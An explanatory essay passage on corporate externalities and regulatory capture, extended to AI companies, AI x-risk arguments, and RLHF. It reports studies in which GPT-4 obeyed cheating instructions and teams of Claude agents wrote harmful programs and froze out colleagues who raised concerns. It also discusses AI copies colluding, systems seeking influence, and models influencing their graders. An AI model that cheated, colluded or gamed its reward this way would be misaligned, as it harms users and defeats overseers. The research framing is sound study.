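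Early deaths make up about 94% of the damage from coal plants, so the result depends heavily on how economists value a life. They usually base that value on what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $600 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, they would together pay $6 million to prevent one expected death. Muller and colleagues used that figure, with lower values for older people. At $2 million per life, coal's damage falls to 0.78 times its value added, and only waste incineration, oil-fired power and sewage treatment still do more damage than the value they add. If every life counts equally regardless of age, or if fine particles are as deadly as some studies suggest, the damage more than doubles.

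A ratio above 1 means that an industry pollutes too much at present, not that it should close. A town without sewage treatment would be much worse off, and a sewage plant's fees may not reflect all the good it does. The profit motive is not the only cause of the pollution, since local governments own most American sewage works. People as well as firms tend to neglect costs that nobody charges them for. Households did $37 billion of damage with their cars and light trucks, and $17 billion by burning fuel at home.

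In *What might disclosure rules reveal about corporate carbon damages?*, Greenstone, Leuz and Breuer (2025) estimated the climate damage caused by about 15,000 listed companies. They multiplied the companies' direct emissions by $190 a ton, an estimate of the harm that each additional ton of carbon dioxide does to the world. The damage averaged about 44% of operating profit, but a few very large emitters pull that average up. For the median company, the figure is only 3.6%, according to the University of Mannheim (2023), where Breuer works. Utilities, materials, energy and transport account for 89% of the damage.

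Most of the emissions figures are estimates, because few companies report their own, and the comparison with profit leaves out firms that made a loss. The result depends just as much on the price per ton. At the $51 that the Obama administration used, the average would be around 12% of profit.

Greenstone and colleagues also say that their data can't be used to divide responsibility between firms and the customers who buy their products. For example, the economist Paul Romer told the Associated Press (2023) that the emissions from moving his belongings to Boston counted against the removal company, but those from the books he drove there himself did not. If people used the figures to punish removal companies, he might drive everything himself and pollute just as much. This is a good objection to using the figures to assign blame, but a weaker one to a carbon tax, which would raise the cost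 of both journeys.

### Benefits that firms cannot charge for

Externalities can also be good. Suppose a baker could spend £20,000 developing an oven that saves 10p a loaf. It would earn her an extra £15,000 before her rivals copied it, and save bread buyers around the country £500,000 after that. She would lose £5,000 on the project, so she has no commercial reason to start it. She invents too little because she can't collect most of the benefit, just as the baker with the smoky oven bakes too much because she doesn't pay for the damage. Patents and public funding for research are partly meant to encourage such inventions.

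Firms still invent a great deal, and most of the value goes to other people. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value of their new technology since 1948, and that most of the rest went to consumers as competition and copying lowered prices. A firm that cares nothing for outsiders can therefore do them great good as well as great harm, and its total effect depends on what it makes and which harms the rules make it pay for.

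### Can firms leave the harm to the state?

The standard defence of profit-seeking is a division of labour in which firms pursue profit and the state taxes or forbids whatever harms other people. This has advantages. A baker who fits a smoke filter out of kindness bears a cost that her rivals avoid, whereas a pollution tax applies to all of them. She also has no special knowledge of how her neighbours value clean air against cheap bread, and nobody elected her to decide. Many experts seem to think the arrangement works tolerably well. In a 2022 survey that Shapira and Zingales cite, 47% of leading financial economists denied that maximising profit creates significant harm to outsiders, and 30% thought it does.

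The division of labour between firms and regulators worked in the removal of lead from petrol. Oil companies began adding lead in the 1920s as a cheap way to stop engines knocking, and public health experts soon warned that the exhaust would poison people. From the mid-1970s most new American cars had catalytic converters, which lead ruins, so the Environmental Protection Agency required many petrol stations to sell unleaded fuel. In 1985 it ordered refiners to cut the lead in leaded petrol by about 90% within a year. Refiners that moved faster could sell credits to those that found it harder, which put a price on lead much as a Pigouvian tax would. The average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than three-quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

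Several things made the limits on lead in fuel possible. Officials could measure lead in fuel and in blood, and they had fairly few refineries to watch. Substitutes for lead existed, and no refiner lost sales to a dirtier rival by obeying, because the limits applied to them all. Carmakers also needed unleaded fuel for their catalytic converters, so the limits had powerful commercial supporters. Even so, the limits came half a century after the first warnings.

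American air has generally become much cleaner. Muller estimates in *Longrun Environmental Accounting in the US Economy* that air pollution damage fell from roughly 30% of national output after the Second World War to under 10% in 2016. Damage was rising as a share of output before the Clean Air Act of 1970 and fell after it. The timing suggests that the Act deserves much of the credit, although timing alone can't separate its effect from those of changes in fuel and industry.

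The government lacked the information about C8 that it had about lead. The main American law on toxic chemicals, which DuPont had helped to shape, took effect in 1976 and presumed that chemicals already in use were safe. The EPA could restrict one only if it had evidence of substantial risk, and manufacturers held most of that evidence. In 1991 the agency offered reduced penalties to companies that reported risks they should have disclosed earlier. It received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous 15 years combined.

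The standard defence therefore can't excuse a firm that conceals the harm it does. To set the right tax or ban the right chemical, regulators need firms to tell them what they know, even when disclosure lowers profits. Climate change raises a different difficulty, since the harm crosses borders and no single government can tax all the emissions.

One alternative is to let shareholders vote on such decisions, since many might refuse to profit from poisoned water. Shapira and Zingales doubt that this would have helped in 1984, because DuPont had a large shareholder with a lot of money at stake and its executives would probably not have told the others the facts. They are also wary of raising fines alone, because that would give companies a stronger reason to hide evidence. They prefer to reward employees who report pollution and to make companies pay sooner. If DuPont had paid 20 years earlier,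 the same penalties would have been worth $746 million in 1984, and the incinerator would have been the cheaper choice if the chance of punishment was above 2.5%.

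## How do firms influence the rules meant to restrain them?

The argument for leaving the state to control corporate harm assumes that the state writes the rules independently of firms. DuPont had helped shape the law that presumed C8 was safe, and many other firms try to shape the rules that apply to them. An AI in training might similarly learn to influence its grader. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers regulation away from the public interest and toward its own.

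### Stigler's theory

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Economists had generally assumed that governments regulate industries to protect the public. The state can tax, forbid and compel, which no company can lawfully do, and Stigler listed four favours an industry might want from it: subsidies, barriers to new competitors, price fixing, and interference with related products. Butter makers, for example, would like the state to suppress margarine and encourage bread.

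Stigler thought that industries generally prefer protection from new competitors to cash subsidies, because subsidies attract more firms to share them. The Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB), which regulated American airlines, had allowed no new long-distance carriers since its creation in 1938. The number of licensed interstate road carriers fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to 16,000 in 1959, although road freight grew greatly. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if they served two or more and so competed with the railway.

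Voters could in principle stop all this, but few have a reason to try. Stigler estimated that America's quotas on imported oil cost at least $5 billion a year, or about $25 for each of some 200 million Americans. He thought the quotas were worth as much to the industry as $2.5 billion in cash. If 100 companies had shared that gain equally, each would have received $25 million and could sensibly have spent $1 million a year on keeping the quotas. A voter who took a day off work to study the quotas and write to Congress would lose more than $25 in pay, and her letter would probably change nothing. A politician who opposes such schemes angers the industries that benefit and gets little thanks from anyone else.

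Sam Peltzman, Stigler's colleague at Chicago, turned the theory into a formal model. In *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976), he concluded that the resources needed to use politics limit both the size of the winning group and its gains. Regulators depend on several groups for support, so they rarely give one of them everything.

Suppose an airline with a monopoly spends £20 on each passenger. At a fare of £60 it carries 40 passengers a day, and it would carry one more for every £1 cut in the fare and one fewer for every £1 increase. The £60 fare earns it £1,600 a day, the highest profit it can make. Cutting the fare to £59 would cost the airline only £1 a day but be worth about £40 to passengers, so a regulator who cares at all about their support will insist on the cut. If he values £1 of the airline's profit as much as £1.50 for its passengers, he will prefer a fare of £40,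 halfway between the £20 cost and the £60 monopoly fare.

Peltzman has since stated a less absolute version of Stigler's thesis. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he points out that rules that benefit the public on balance can also protect large firms from small ones. For instance, an established company can afford the expense of proving a new drug safe and effective more easily than a start-up can.

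### Money, jobs and expertise

Companies spend much more on lobbying than on campaign contributions, though contributions are the most visible channel of influence. In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) studied large American companies that together spent $772 million a year on federal lobbying between 2003 and 2014. Such companies' political action committees, which give to candidates, typically contributed about a tenth of what the companies spent on lobbying. Lobbyists put pressure on politicians and officials, but they also give them information. Some of it is useful, since an official who has never run a refinery needs to find out what a rule would cost refineries.

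A third channel is the movement of staff between firms and regulators. In May 2011 a member of the Federal Communications Commission announced that she was leaving to work for the cable company Comcast, four months after voting to approve its takeover of NBC Universal. Officials who hope for such jobs may go easy on future employers. But companies also hire former officials for what they know, and her move doesn't show that the prospect of a job changed her vote. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, compare this kind of evidence to a quarrel between a father and son shortly before the father's murder, which makes the son a suspect but isn't enough to convict him.

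Control of expertise is harder to notice. Ramanna (2015), in *Thin Political Markets*, studied how the United States sets accounting rules and estimated that between five and 50 people in the world really understand a typical issue. These people usually also have the most money at stake. Outside experts are little help, because much of the relevant knowledge comes from doing the work. The public doesn't follow these issues, so politicians and journalists have no reason to either.

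His main example is goodwill, the amount by which the price of a company exceeds the value of its assets minus its debts. If someone pays $100,000 for a coffee shop with assets of $75,000 and debts of $30,000, the goodwill is $55,000. Buyers used to spread this cost over the years they expected the purchase to pay off. Over ten years, the coffee shop's goodwill would reduce reported profit by $5,500 a year. In 2000 Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and several audit firms attended a meeting of the private board that writes the rules. The banks, which earn fees from takeovers, proposed that companies should record a cost only when their managers judged that the goodwill had lost value. Cisco, which bought many companies, supported a similar approach at a later meeting. The board adopted the banks' approach in 2001.

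The new rule relied on managers to report their own mistakes. Ramanna and a colleague found that only 31% of companies that had very probably overpaid for an acquisition recorded a loss. Chief executives were less likely to record one when it would affect their bonuses. The audit firms had accepted managers' estimates when the board was writing the rule, but when shareholders later sued Ernst & Young over a client's goodwill, its lawyers argued that such estimates are "inherently judgmental". Ramanna found that no single group was to blame, because different specialists get involved in each issue and shape only the rule they care about.

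The old method was also somewhat arbitrary, since goodwill doesn't lose value on a fixed schedule. Acquirers lost something in the same reform too, because it abolished a merger accounting method that had let many companies avoid recording goodwill at all. Still, the new rule gave managers discretion over a figure that affected their own pay, and hardly anyone outside the industry was there to object.

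### Charity and regulatory comments

An official who distrusts what a company says about a rule may trust a charity that agrees with the company. American agencies must publish most proposed rules, invite comments, and consider those comments before issuing the final versions. Bertrand and colleagues collected nearly a million comments that organisations made between 2003 and 2016, and matched them with tax records of grants from large companies' charitable foundations.

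In a given year, a company and a charity had on average only a 0.175% chance of commenting on the same rule. A donation from the company to the charity in the same or the previous year raised that chance by 0.133 percentage points, or 76%. This estimate compares each pair with itself over time, so it isn't simply the result of drug companies giving to medical charities. In the strictest test the increase was 46%, and donations made after the comments showed no such link.

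The researchers then compared the wording by computer and found that a charity's comments were slightly more like the company's after a donation, though this result was only borderline significant when they compared each pair of charity and company with itself over time. Finally, they examined the agencies' published discussions of the finished rules. When a charity that had recently received a company's money also commented, the discussion was closer to that company's comment by 16% of a standard deviation, enough to move an average comment from the 50th to about the 56th percentile of similarity. Controlling for the company's lobbying spending did not change the estimate.

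For example, Bank of America's foundation gave $150,000 in 2010 to the Greenlining Institute, which promotes access to housing and credit for poor families. The next year the bank and the institute both argued that a proposed mortgage rule would prevent people from buying homes. Bertrand and colleagues don't accuse either of deception. Their results could mean that some charities change their comments for money, or that companies give to charities that already agree with them, which can then afford to comment. Even in the second case, an official who doesn't know about the donation will take the comment for independent support. The study measured what agencies wrote about their rules, so it can't show how often a donation changed the rule itself.

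Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* that 6.3% of large companies' charitable giving may be politically motivated. That amount is 2.5 times what the companies' political action committees contribute, and taxpayers subsidise it.

### What would prove capture?

Stigler thought that researchers should work out the real purpose of a regulation from who gains by it. Carpenter and Moss object that almost every rule benefits somebody, so anyone who looks for a winner will find one. They require three things of a claim of capture:

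1. It should say what the public interest required, in terms specific enough that others could show it to be wrong.
2. It should show that policy moved away from this and toward what the industry wanted.
3. It should show that the industry intended the change, and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

They also treat capture as a matter of degree. An industry may weaken a rule that still does more good than harm, and abolishing that rule would make the public worse off. They use the term "corrosive capture" for cases where an industry gets rid of rules or stops officials enforcing them, whereas Stigler was mostly concerned with rules that keep competitors out.

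The CAB is probably the strongest American case. The public had an interest in cheap flights, and airlines that flew only within California, which the board did not regulate, charged around half as much as regulated airlines for similar distances. The board kept fares high and new airlines out, as the existing airlines would have wanted. That satisfies the first two requirements. But Carpenter and Moss think the evidence on the third is incomplete even here, because an agency can favour an industry out of habit or a sincere fear of disorder.

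The Federal Radio Commission's 1927 decision not to widen the broadcasting band is a weak example of firms influencing regulation, although scholars long treated it as a classic one. The decision protected existing stations from new competitors, but there is little sign that they brought it about. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Regulatory Case Studies*, report that radio manufacturers and listeners' groups also supported it, and that the existing stations were among the groups most divided on the question.

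Capture is harder to judge in the case of the Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling. In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig released about 4.9 million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. Government investigators had already found that some of the agency's staff took gifts from oil companies and had sexual relationships with oil company employees. *Captured by Disaster* (Carrigan, 2014) says that at first glance this was perhaps the clearest case of capture in recent history. But most of the misconduct took place in the Colorado-based unit that collected oil revenue, while the safety regulators worked mainly near the Gulf. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) reports Carrigan's view that critics had paid too little attention to pressure from Congress, presidents and the public to produce more energy. His argument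 weakens the case for capture but does not rule it out, because investigators also found that inspectors in a Louisiana office had accepted gifts.

### Airlines and trucks

Congress has deregulated industries over their objections, which is hard to explain if industries control their regulators. In 1978 it removed most controls on air fares and routes, although most big airlines opposed the change and only some, such as United, supported it. Two years later it opened up trucking despite opposition from the truckers' trade association and their union, the Teamsters. Moore, in *Rail and Truck Reform*, recalls that defenders of regulation predicted chaos, cut-throat competition and eventually monopoly.

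McDonnell's *What caused airline deregulation* summarises Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk's argument that industry had captured the agencies, but that politicians then used public hearings to expose them. Reformers also gained control from inside when Alfred Kahn, an economist who favoured competition, became chairman of the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1977. He began to loosen its rules before Congress acted.

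Stigler's theory can accommodate some of this. Peltzman (1989), in *The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation*, describes it as treating politicians as self-interested, and cheaper flights won votes in a decade of high inflation. The airlines also had less profit to defend than it seemed, because they couldn't compete on price and had spent much of it competing with extra flights and better meals. But low profits don't explain the deregulation of trucking, where licences were still selling for large sums shortly before the reform. It is also much easier to fit the theory to deregulation afterwards than it was to predict deregulation from it. The reforms show that an industry can lose its hold on a regulator once the costs of regulation become visible. Cheap flights in California made the costs of airline regulation easy to see, but the CAB had still protected the airlines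 for 40 years.

### AI companies

Critics accuse AI companies of both kinds of capture, keeping competitors out and weakening the rules. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" at the expense of start-ups. Other critics say that OpenAI, Meta and their investors want to prevent any serious regulation.

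AI companies, investors and executives have funded political groups that support opposing policies. Leading the Future, a political committee that can raise unlimited sums, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its backers argue that differing state laws would slow American companies down and help China, and that Congress should set a single national standard. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. This split fits Peltzman's account better than that of one industry buying the rules it wants.

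States have passed AI laws despite the industry's political spending. In September 2025 California passed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. OpenAI and Meta lobbied against it, while Anthropic endorsed it. New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, that June, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. After the industry objected, the governor negotiated a version closer to California's, with a maximum of $1 million. The companies had worked for this change, but it is less clear whether it went against the public interest. Similar rules in two big states are cheaper to follow, but a $1 million fine may not deter a company with $500 million in annual revenue, since it is only 0.2% of that amount.

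In 2025 several AI companies and investors came closer to corrosive capture when they supported a proposal in Congress to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The proposal contained no national safety rules to replace the state ones, though there is a reasonable argument for one national standard. Carpenter and Moss describe a precedent from the 1990s and early 2000s, when federal banking regulators exempted national banks from state mortgage laws. The AI proposal does not meet the second requirement, because the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

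SB 53 also makes Sacks's accusation against Anthropic hard to sustain. The law's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and Anthropic says it supported exempting smaller developers to protect start-ups. The law may still give Anthropic some advantage over its large rivals, since a company that already publishes a safety plan loses little when the law requires all large developers to publish one.

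Anthropic has also faced the opposite criticism. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that the company was circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic's bill would not have required outside evaluators to hold a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said that this wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

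A high standard of proof would protect companies from arbitrary officials, but it could also stop the government from acting on a grave danger that was still a year away. The draft shows what Anthropic was prepared to propose. It does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for evidence of capture, because a draft changes no policy, and outsiders objected as soon as they saw it.

That response was possible because the public cares far more about AI than it did about goodwill. The details of regulation, such as which tests a model must pass and what counts as an adequate safeguard, may get less attention, and many of the people who know most about them work for AI companies or hope to. An agency that dealt only with AI companies would also be in much the same position as the CAB, because a single industry would supply most of its information and many of its staff's future jobs.

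## Why have profit-seeking firms not done far more damage?

Firms have poisoned rivers, hidden fees and helped to write the rules meant to restrain them, yet most people live alongside them comfortably enough. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, used this fact to test a common argument that advanced AI would lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a disaster of similar scale and permanence. The argument has three steps:

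1. People will probably build superhuman AI systems that pursue goals, because such systems are useful.
2. Those goals will probably be terrible for humanity. Nobody knows how to specify good goals precisely or how to make an AI adopt them. Bad goals can also look good for a while. An AI that wants only to maximise a company's revenue might serve the company well until it was powerful enough to harm society openly.
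3. Such systems would take control of the future from humans, either suddenly or by gradually accumulating power and resources.

Grace then replaced "AI system" with "corporation". Corporations pursue goals because investors want them to. Their goals differ from what people in general want, and nobody knows how to write human values into a company's charter. Large corporations can do things that no individual can, and they accumulate money and influence. The argument therefore seems to imply that corporations will ruin the world. Grace concluded that the argument proves too much, since corporations cause real problems but few people expect them to end humanity. Corporations may be safer because they consist of humans, or because they are not clever or single-minded enough. If so, she wrote, anyone making the argument about AI needs to include these factors and show that AI is different.

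This is a reason to want a better argument, not proof that AI is safe. Grace thought existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern, though she didn't see how anyone could consider it overwhelmingly likely.

### What the record of firms can show

The world's survival so far is only modest evidence that firms are safe. If firms together had carried a 0.5% chance of causing a global catastrophe each year since 1844, when Britain made companies easy to register, the chance of getting through those 182 years without one would be about 40%. Survival is strong evidence against an annual risk of 3%, because the chance would then be less than 1%.

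The most powerful human organisations are governments, so they may be a better comparison than corporations if the worry is about powerful AI systems. Governments have a worse record. Some have killed millions of their own citizens, and several have built nuclear arsenals that they came close to using by mistake. Governments also stop companies from doing such things, for example by forbidding them to keep nuclear weapons, so the good behaviour of companies partly reflects the strength of the states that govern them.

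The East India Company shows what a firm could do where no stronger state restrained it. During the Bengal famine of 1770, which killed at least a million people by most estimates, it kept collecting land tax. By the early 19th century it ruled much of India with a private army of around 200,000 men, and the British government took over its territories only in 1858. Even so, no company or government has ruled the whole world, and none has lasted forever. The history of human organisations therefore gives good reason to fear great disasters, but less reason to expect a permanent one.

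### How a firm differs from a superhuman AI

A firm can do far more than an individual when many people can divide the work. Boeing can design an airliner that none of its engineers could design alone. Extra people help much less with a problem that a single mind has to grasp as a whole. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of tens of thousands of people who voted on each of their moves.

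Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article on a reference site that Yudkowsky co-founded, argues that business strategy is more like a board game than aircraft design. A company is therefore often a worse strategist than its cleverest employee, and sometimes worse than its chief executive. It also can't think faster than its staff, because hiring 10,000 people doesn't make any of them think faster. It can't redesign their minds either. It can reorganise its departments, but that often adds bureaucracy but not intelligence.

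The people inside a firm also have their own interests. If a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, its shareholders would get much of the benefit, while the people who arranged the killing would risk prison. Tobacco companies have done enormous harm, but their employees would presumably object to a plan that killed everybody, including themselves. Competitors, governments, trading partners and the public outside the firm all think at about the same speed as its managers.

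A superhuman AI might escape all of these limits. Arbital describes one that thinks much faster than people, improves its own algorithms, and uses any computers it gains to run more copies of itself, which all cooperate perfectly. A company can't outgrow the rest of humanity in any comparable way. Walmart, the largest private employer, has about 2.1 million staff, or roughly one in every 4,000 people in the world, and they don't all want the same things.

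This list meets Grace's demand, because it names what protects people from firms and explains why those protections might not work against an AI. But much of it concerns an AI far more capable than any human. An AI only as capable as a good manager would still face rivals and governments, although it could already be faster and easier to copy than the manager. So the record of firms is more or less reassuring depending on how capable the AI is.

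### Which restraints would also apply to AI

| Restraint | How it limits a firm | Would it limit an AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Courts can fine the firm and imprison its managers | Partly: courts can punish its owners, but prison doesn't deter software |
| Rivals | Customers and investors can go elsewhere | Yes, if rival systems are about as capable and don't collude |
| Customers | The firm needs their money | Yes, while it depends on income from people |
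| Human staff | They can refuse, resign or tell a journalist | Only if the AI itself refuses or reports wrongdoing |
| Human speed | Regulators have time to respond | Much less |
| Costly copying | Recruiting and training take years | Much less: computing power is the main limit |

Rivals may not restrain AI as well as they restrain firms, because copies of one AI model may find it easier to conspire than people do. Modern weapons have made each soldier much deadlier, but a soldier who wants to seize power still has to persuade others to join the plot, and coups often fail because the plotters don't trust one another. Copies of a model might not have that difficulty.

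Experiments have measured how much restraint human staff add beyond the other restraints. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid people according to the die rolls they reported, from one cent for a 1 to six cents for a 6. Some participants wrote instructions for an agent who would report ten rolls for them. When the instructions asked for as much cheating as possible, human agents obeyed 42% of the time, although refusing could cost them a bonus. OpenAI's GPT-4 obeyed 93% of the time, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. In a second task, where cheating meant hiding income from a tax that went to the Red Cross, people obeyed 26% of the time and GPT-4 61%.

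Such differences compound when a plan needs several people. Suppose a fraud requires the help of five employees, each of whom would agree 42% of the time regardless of what the others did. All five would agree only about 1% of the time. With five AI agents that each agreed 93% of the time, the figure would be about 70%. It would probably be higher if the five were copies of one model, because they would tend to make the same decision.

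Employees are a weaker safeguard in real companies than in the experiment. Managers can choose whom to ask, a salary is harder to give up than a few cents, and DuPont's staff mostly kept quiet about C8. The models in the experiment are also old, and newer ones may refuse more often. Köbis and colleagues found that the models obeyed far less often when the instructions ended with an explicit ban on misreporting. If a developer succeeded in training a model to refuse, it would act as a check in every company that used it, as a reluctant employee does.

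Delegating to a machine also changes what people ask for. About 95% of participants were honest when they reported their own rolls. When they instead set a machine's dial anywhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", only about 15% chose full accuracy. A manager who would never tell an employee to deceive customers might be willing to tell a machine to raise profit and ask no further questions.

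### When AI agents do a firm's work

An AI agent is a model that can take actions, such as running programs and sending messages, as well as answer questions. If each agent in a company refused to do serious harm, we might expect the company to be at least as careful as a single agent. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving the same jobs to one agent and to teams of agents running on the same model. Ten of the jobs were consulting projects based on conduct that American regulators had alleged to be unlawful. One asked how a regional bank could increase its profits, which a real lender had allegedly done by discriminating.

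With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams wrote proposals that were better for business but ethically worse. The ethics gap was 2.9 points on a seven-point scale, or 2.3 points excluding cases in which the model refused the job. Some agents emailed ethical concerns to their colleagues, who ignored the emails and then left those agents out of the discussion.

The gap nearly disappeared in the consulting projects with the newer Opus 4.5, but it persisted when the agents built a news recommendation system. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap in two OpenAI models, though one of them scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone.

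Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues investigated the causes in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026). In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less.

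No program could both catch 95% of sepsis cases and keep to the budget. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27. Treating 27 would cost $108,000 and discharging the other 73 would cost $36,500, an average of $1,445 per patient. A program that kept to the budget could treat only 14 patients, so it would miss at least half the cases.

A lone agent usually gave more weight to saving patients than a team of one project manager and eight programmers did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the lone agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about one point with Sonnet 4.6. However, more capable models did not always do worse in teams. In a second task, keeping misinformation out of news recommendations, Mythos Preview had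 the smallest gap, at 3 points.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it endangered patients, and to fix it if they did notice. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, although they explained the news results less well. Neither reviewing each other's work nor a group chat reliably helped. The most effective change was having the manager write down the safety requirements and put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety, with authority to change anyone's code.

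Human companies have the same weakness. DuPont's medical department wanted the company to stop using C8 but didn't have the authority to make it stop. Neither study included human teams, so we can't tell from them whether a company of AI agents would behave worse than an ordinary one. The second study also tested only Claude models. But a developer who has checked that a model behaves well alone can't assume that a company staffed by copies of it will too.

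### Christiano's forecast

Better machines could also change what a company finds profitable. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) distinguished goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. A company can easily measure whether it has persuaded someone to buy a pension, but not whether the pension will give that person a better old age. Trial and error works well for the first goal and badly for the second. Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, so Christiano expected the gap between how well we can pursue the two kinds of goal to grow.

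He predicted that companies' pursuit of profit would eventually consist mostly of "manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft". For a while, people would respond by choosing better measures and banning the worst abuses. But as the economy became too complicated for them to understand, they would need AI to design the remedies. They would have to judge that AI by something measurable too. For example, a consumer agency might train a system to reduce complaints and get one that makes complaining difficult.

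Suppose one in 1,000 possible changes to a bakery's website would raise profit by misleading customers without their noticing. A baker who tries ten changes a year will find such a change about once a century. An AI that tries 10,000 a year will find ten a year, and may keep them all without anyone having decided to deceive customers. But if one change in 100 made the website more useful, the AI would also find 100 honest improvements a year. Christiano's forecast therefore depends on honest improvements running out first, or on manipulation improving faster than people's defences against it. He gave reasons to expect this but no measurements, and "eventually" could mean ten years or 100.

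Christiano also feared that training might produce systems that seek influence for themselves. They would behave well as long as this was the best way to gain influence, but an automated company might one day take the money and run. Such systems resemble the baker who stays honest only while her future sales are worth more to her than cheating.

### Gradual disempowerment

Humans could lose control even if every AI did what its owner asked. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people tolerably well largely because they need people. Companies need workers, and because those workers have wages to spend, companies also have reason to please them as customers. In the United States, wages and other pay for labour make up about 60% of national output, and consumer spending about 70%. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and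 officials, and the soldiers and officials could refuse orders.

If AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most work, each company will be under pressure to replace its staff, and then to stop having humans check the AI's decisions, because checking is slow. Workers who lose their wages have less to spend, so companies have less reason to serve them. Companies can also use their profits to lobby against limits on automation. A government that taxes AI companies instead of wages may need its citizens less, as some oil-rich states do. It could give everyone an income, but depending on the government for their living would leave people with less power to make demands of it.

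This argument challenges Barnett's hope that markets will keep AI in line with what customers want, because customers have influence only while they have money. But if machines replace all the workers in a bakery, the money that paid their wages goes to the machines' owners or to buyers through lower prices. Widespread share ownership, or a tax that pays for a basic income, could leave most people richer. Kulveit and colleagues accept this possibility, but think people could still lose influence over what the economy produces. In their worst case, AI-run businesses outbid humans for land and energy until people can't afford necessities. That would require human owners to lose effective control of their companies, or AI systems to own property themselves. Automation makes both more likely without guaranteeing either.

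Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios show society sliding towards disaster with hardly any opposition. In practice, people organise, strike, vote and change their minds about a technology, which can slow or reverse a trend. The criticism is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who consider whether people would notice and resist, and argue that companies and governments would have growing means to overcome resistance. But they don't show that resistance would usually fail. The removal of lead from petrol suggests that it can succeed, although that took half a century and the oil companies could not make decisions at machine speed. Jedlička also expects that the mere anticipation of advanced AI could cause serious social conflict.

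### Can AI strengthen customers and regulators?

The people whom firms might exploit can use the same technology. An AI assistant could read every line of a bank's terms, add up the hidden fees and move its user's account to a better bank. That would remove much of the hidden-fee bank's advantage in the earlier example. A regulator with few staff could search millions of company documents for the kind of evidence that Robert Bilott's team had to find by hand. Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend developing AI delegates that represent people's interests and can keep up with automated competitors.

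These tools would help most where the information already exists and people lack the time to use it, as with bank charges. They would help less where a firm keeps the evidence to itself, as DuPont did with C8, unless the regulator could also legally demand the firm's files. Firms would have AI too, and could use it to design fees that are harder for a customer's assistant to detect. A large bank can also spend far more on AI than any one customer, although a single good assistant could serve millions of customers and spread the cost among them. The assistant would also have to work for the customer, because earning commissions from the banks it recommended might create an incentive to overlook their fees.

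## What does an AI learn when it is trained on users' approval?

If the developer of an AI assistant refuses commissions from banks and trains it only to please its users, their approval becomes a proxy for customer benefit, much as profit is for a firm. Approval is a good proxy only if users can tell which answers serve them well.

### From ratings to a reward

Training on ratings usually begins by showing people two answers to the same question and asking which is better. Nobody could compare all the answers that a model writes during training, so the developer uses the comparisons to fit a second network, called a reward model, which gives any answer a score *r*. The standard method assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

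**P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* = *r*(A) − *r*(B)**

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. The developer adjusts the reward model so that the formula gives the choices people actually made the highest possible probability. If raters chose B over A in 731 of 1,000 comparisons, the best fit would put B one point ahead. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

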